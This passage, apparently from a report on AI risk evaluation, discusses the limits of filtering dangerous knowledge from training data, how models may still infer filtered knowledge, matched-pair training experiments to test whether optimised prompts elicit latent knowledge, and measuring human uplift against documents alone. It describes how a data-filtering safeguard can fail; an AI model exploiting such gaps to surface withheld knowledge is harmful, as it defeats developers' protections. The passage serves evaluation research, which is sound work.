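An evaluation should also account for other limits of filtering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and errors are hard to avoid in very large datasets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that models can sometimes infer general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data, so they may still infer some of the filtered knowledge from the documents that remain. It also notes that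 model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often omit how much data the developers filtered. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a low score reflects filtering, weak elicitation or a small model.

Matched pairs of models like these could also improve the evaluation. Researchers could train two models identically, except that one would see no text on a harmless subject such as chess openings or heraldry. They would then be almost certain whether each model had knowledge of that subject. They could run the same optimiser on both models with the same questions. If only the model trained on the subject improved, that would be strong evidence that the optimised prompt drew out knowledge the model already had.

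If the supplied documents already contain the answer, a model that scores highly with them may have added nothing that a person could not get by reading them. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a language model. Before treating a high score as a danger, evaluators should therefore also measure how well people do with the documents alone, and how much better they do with both the documents and the model.
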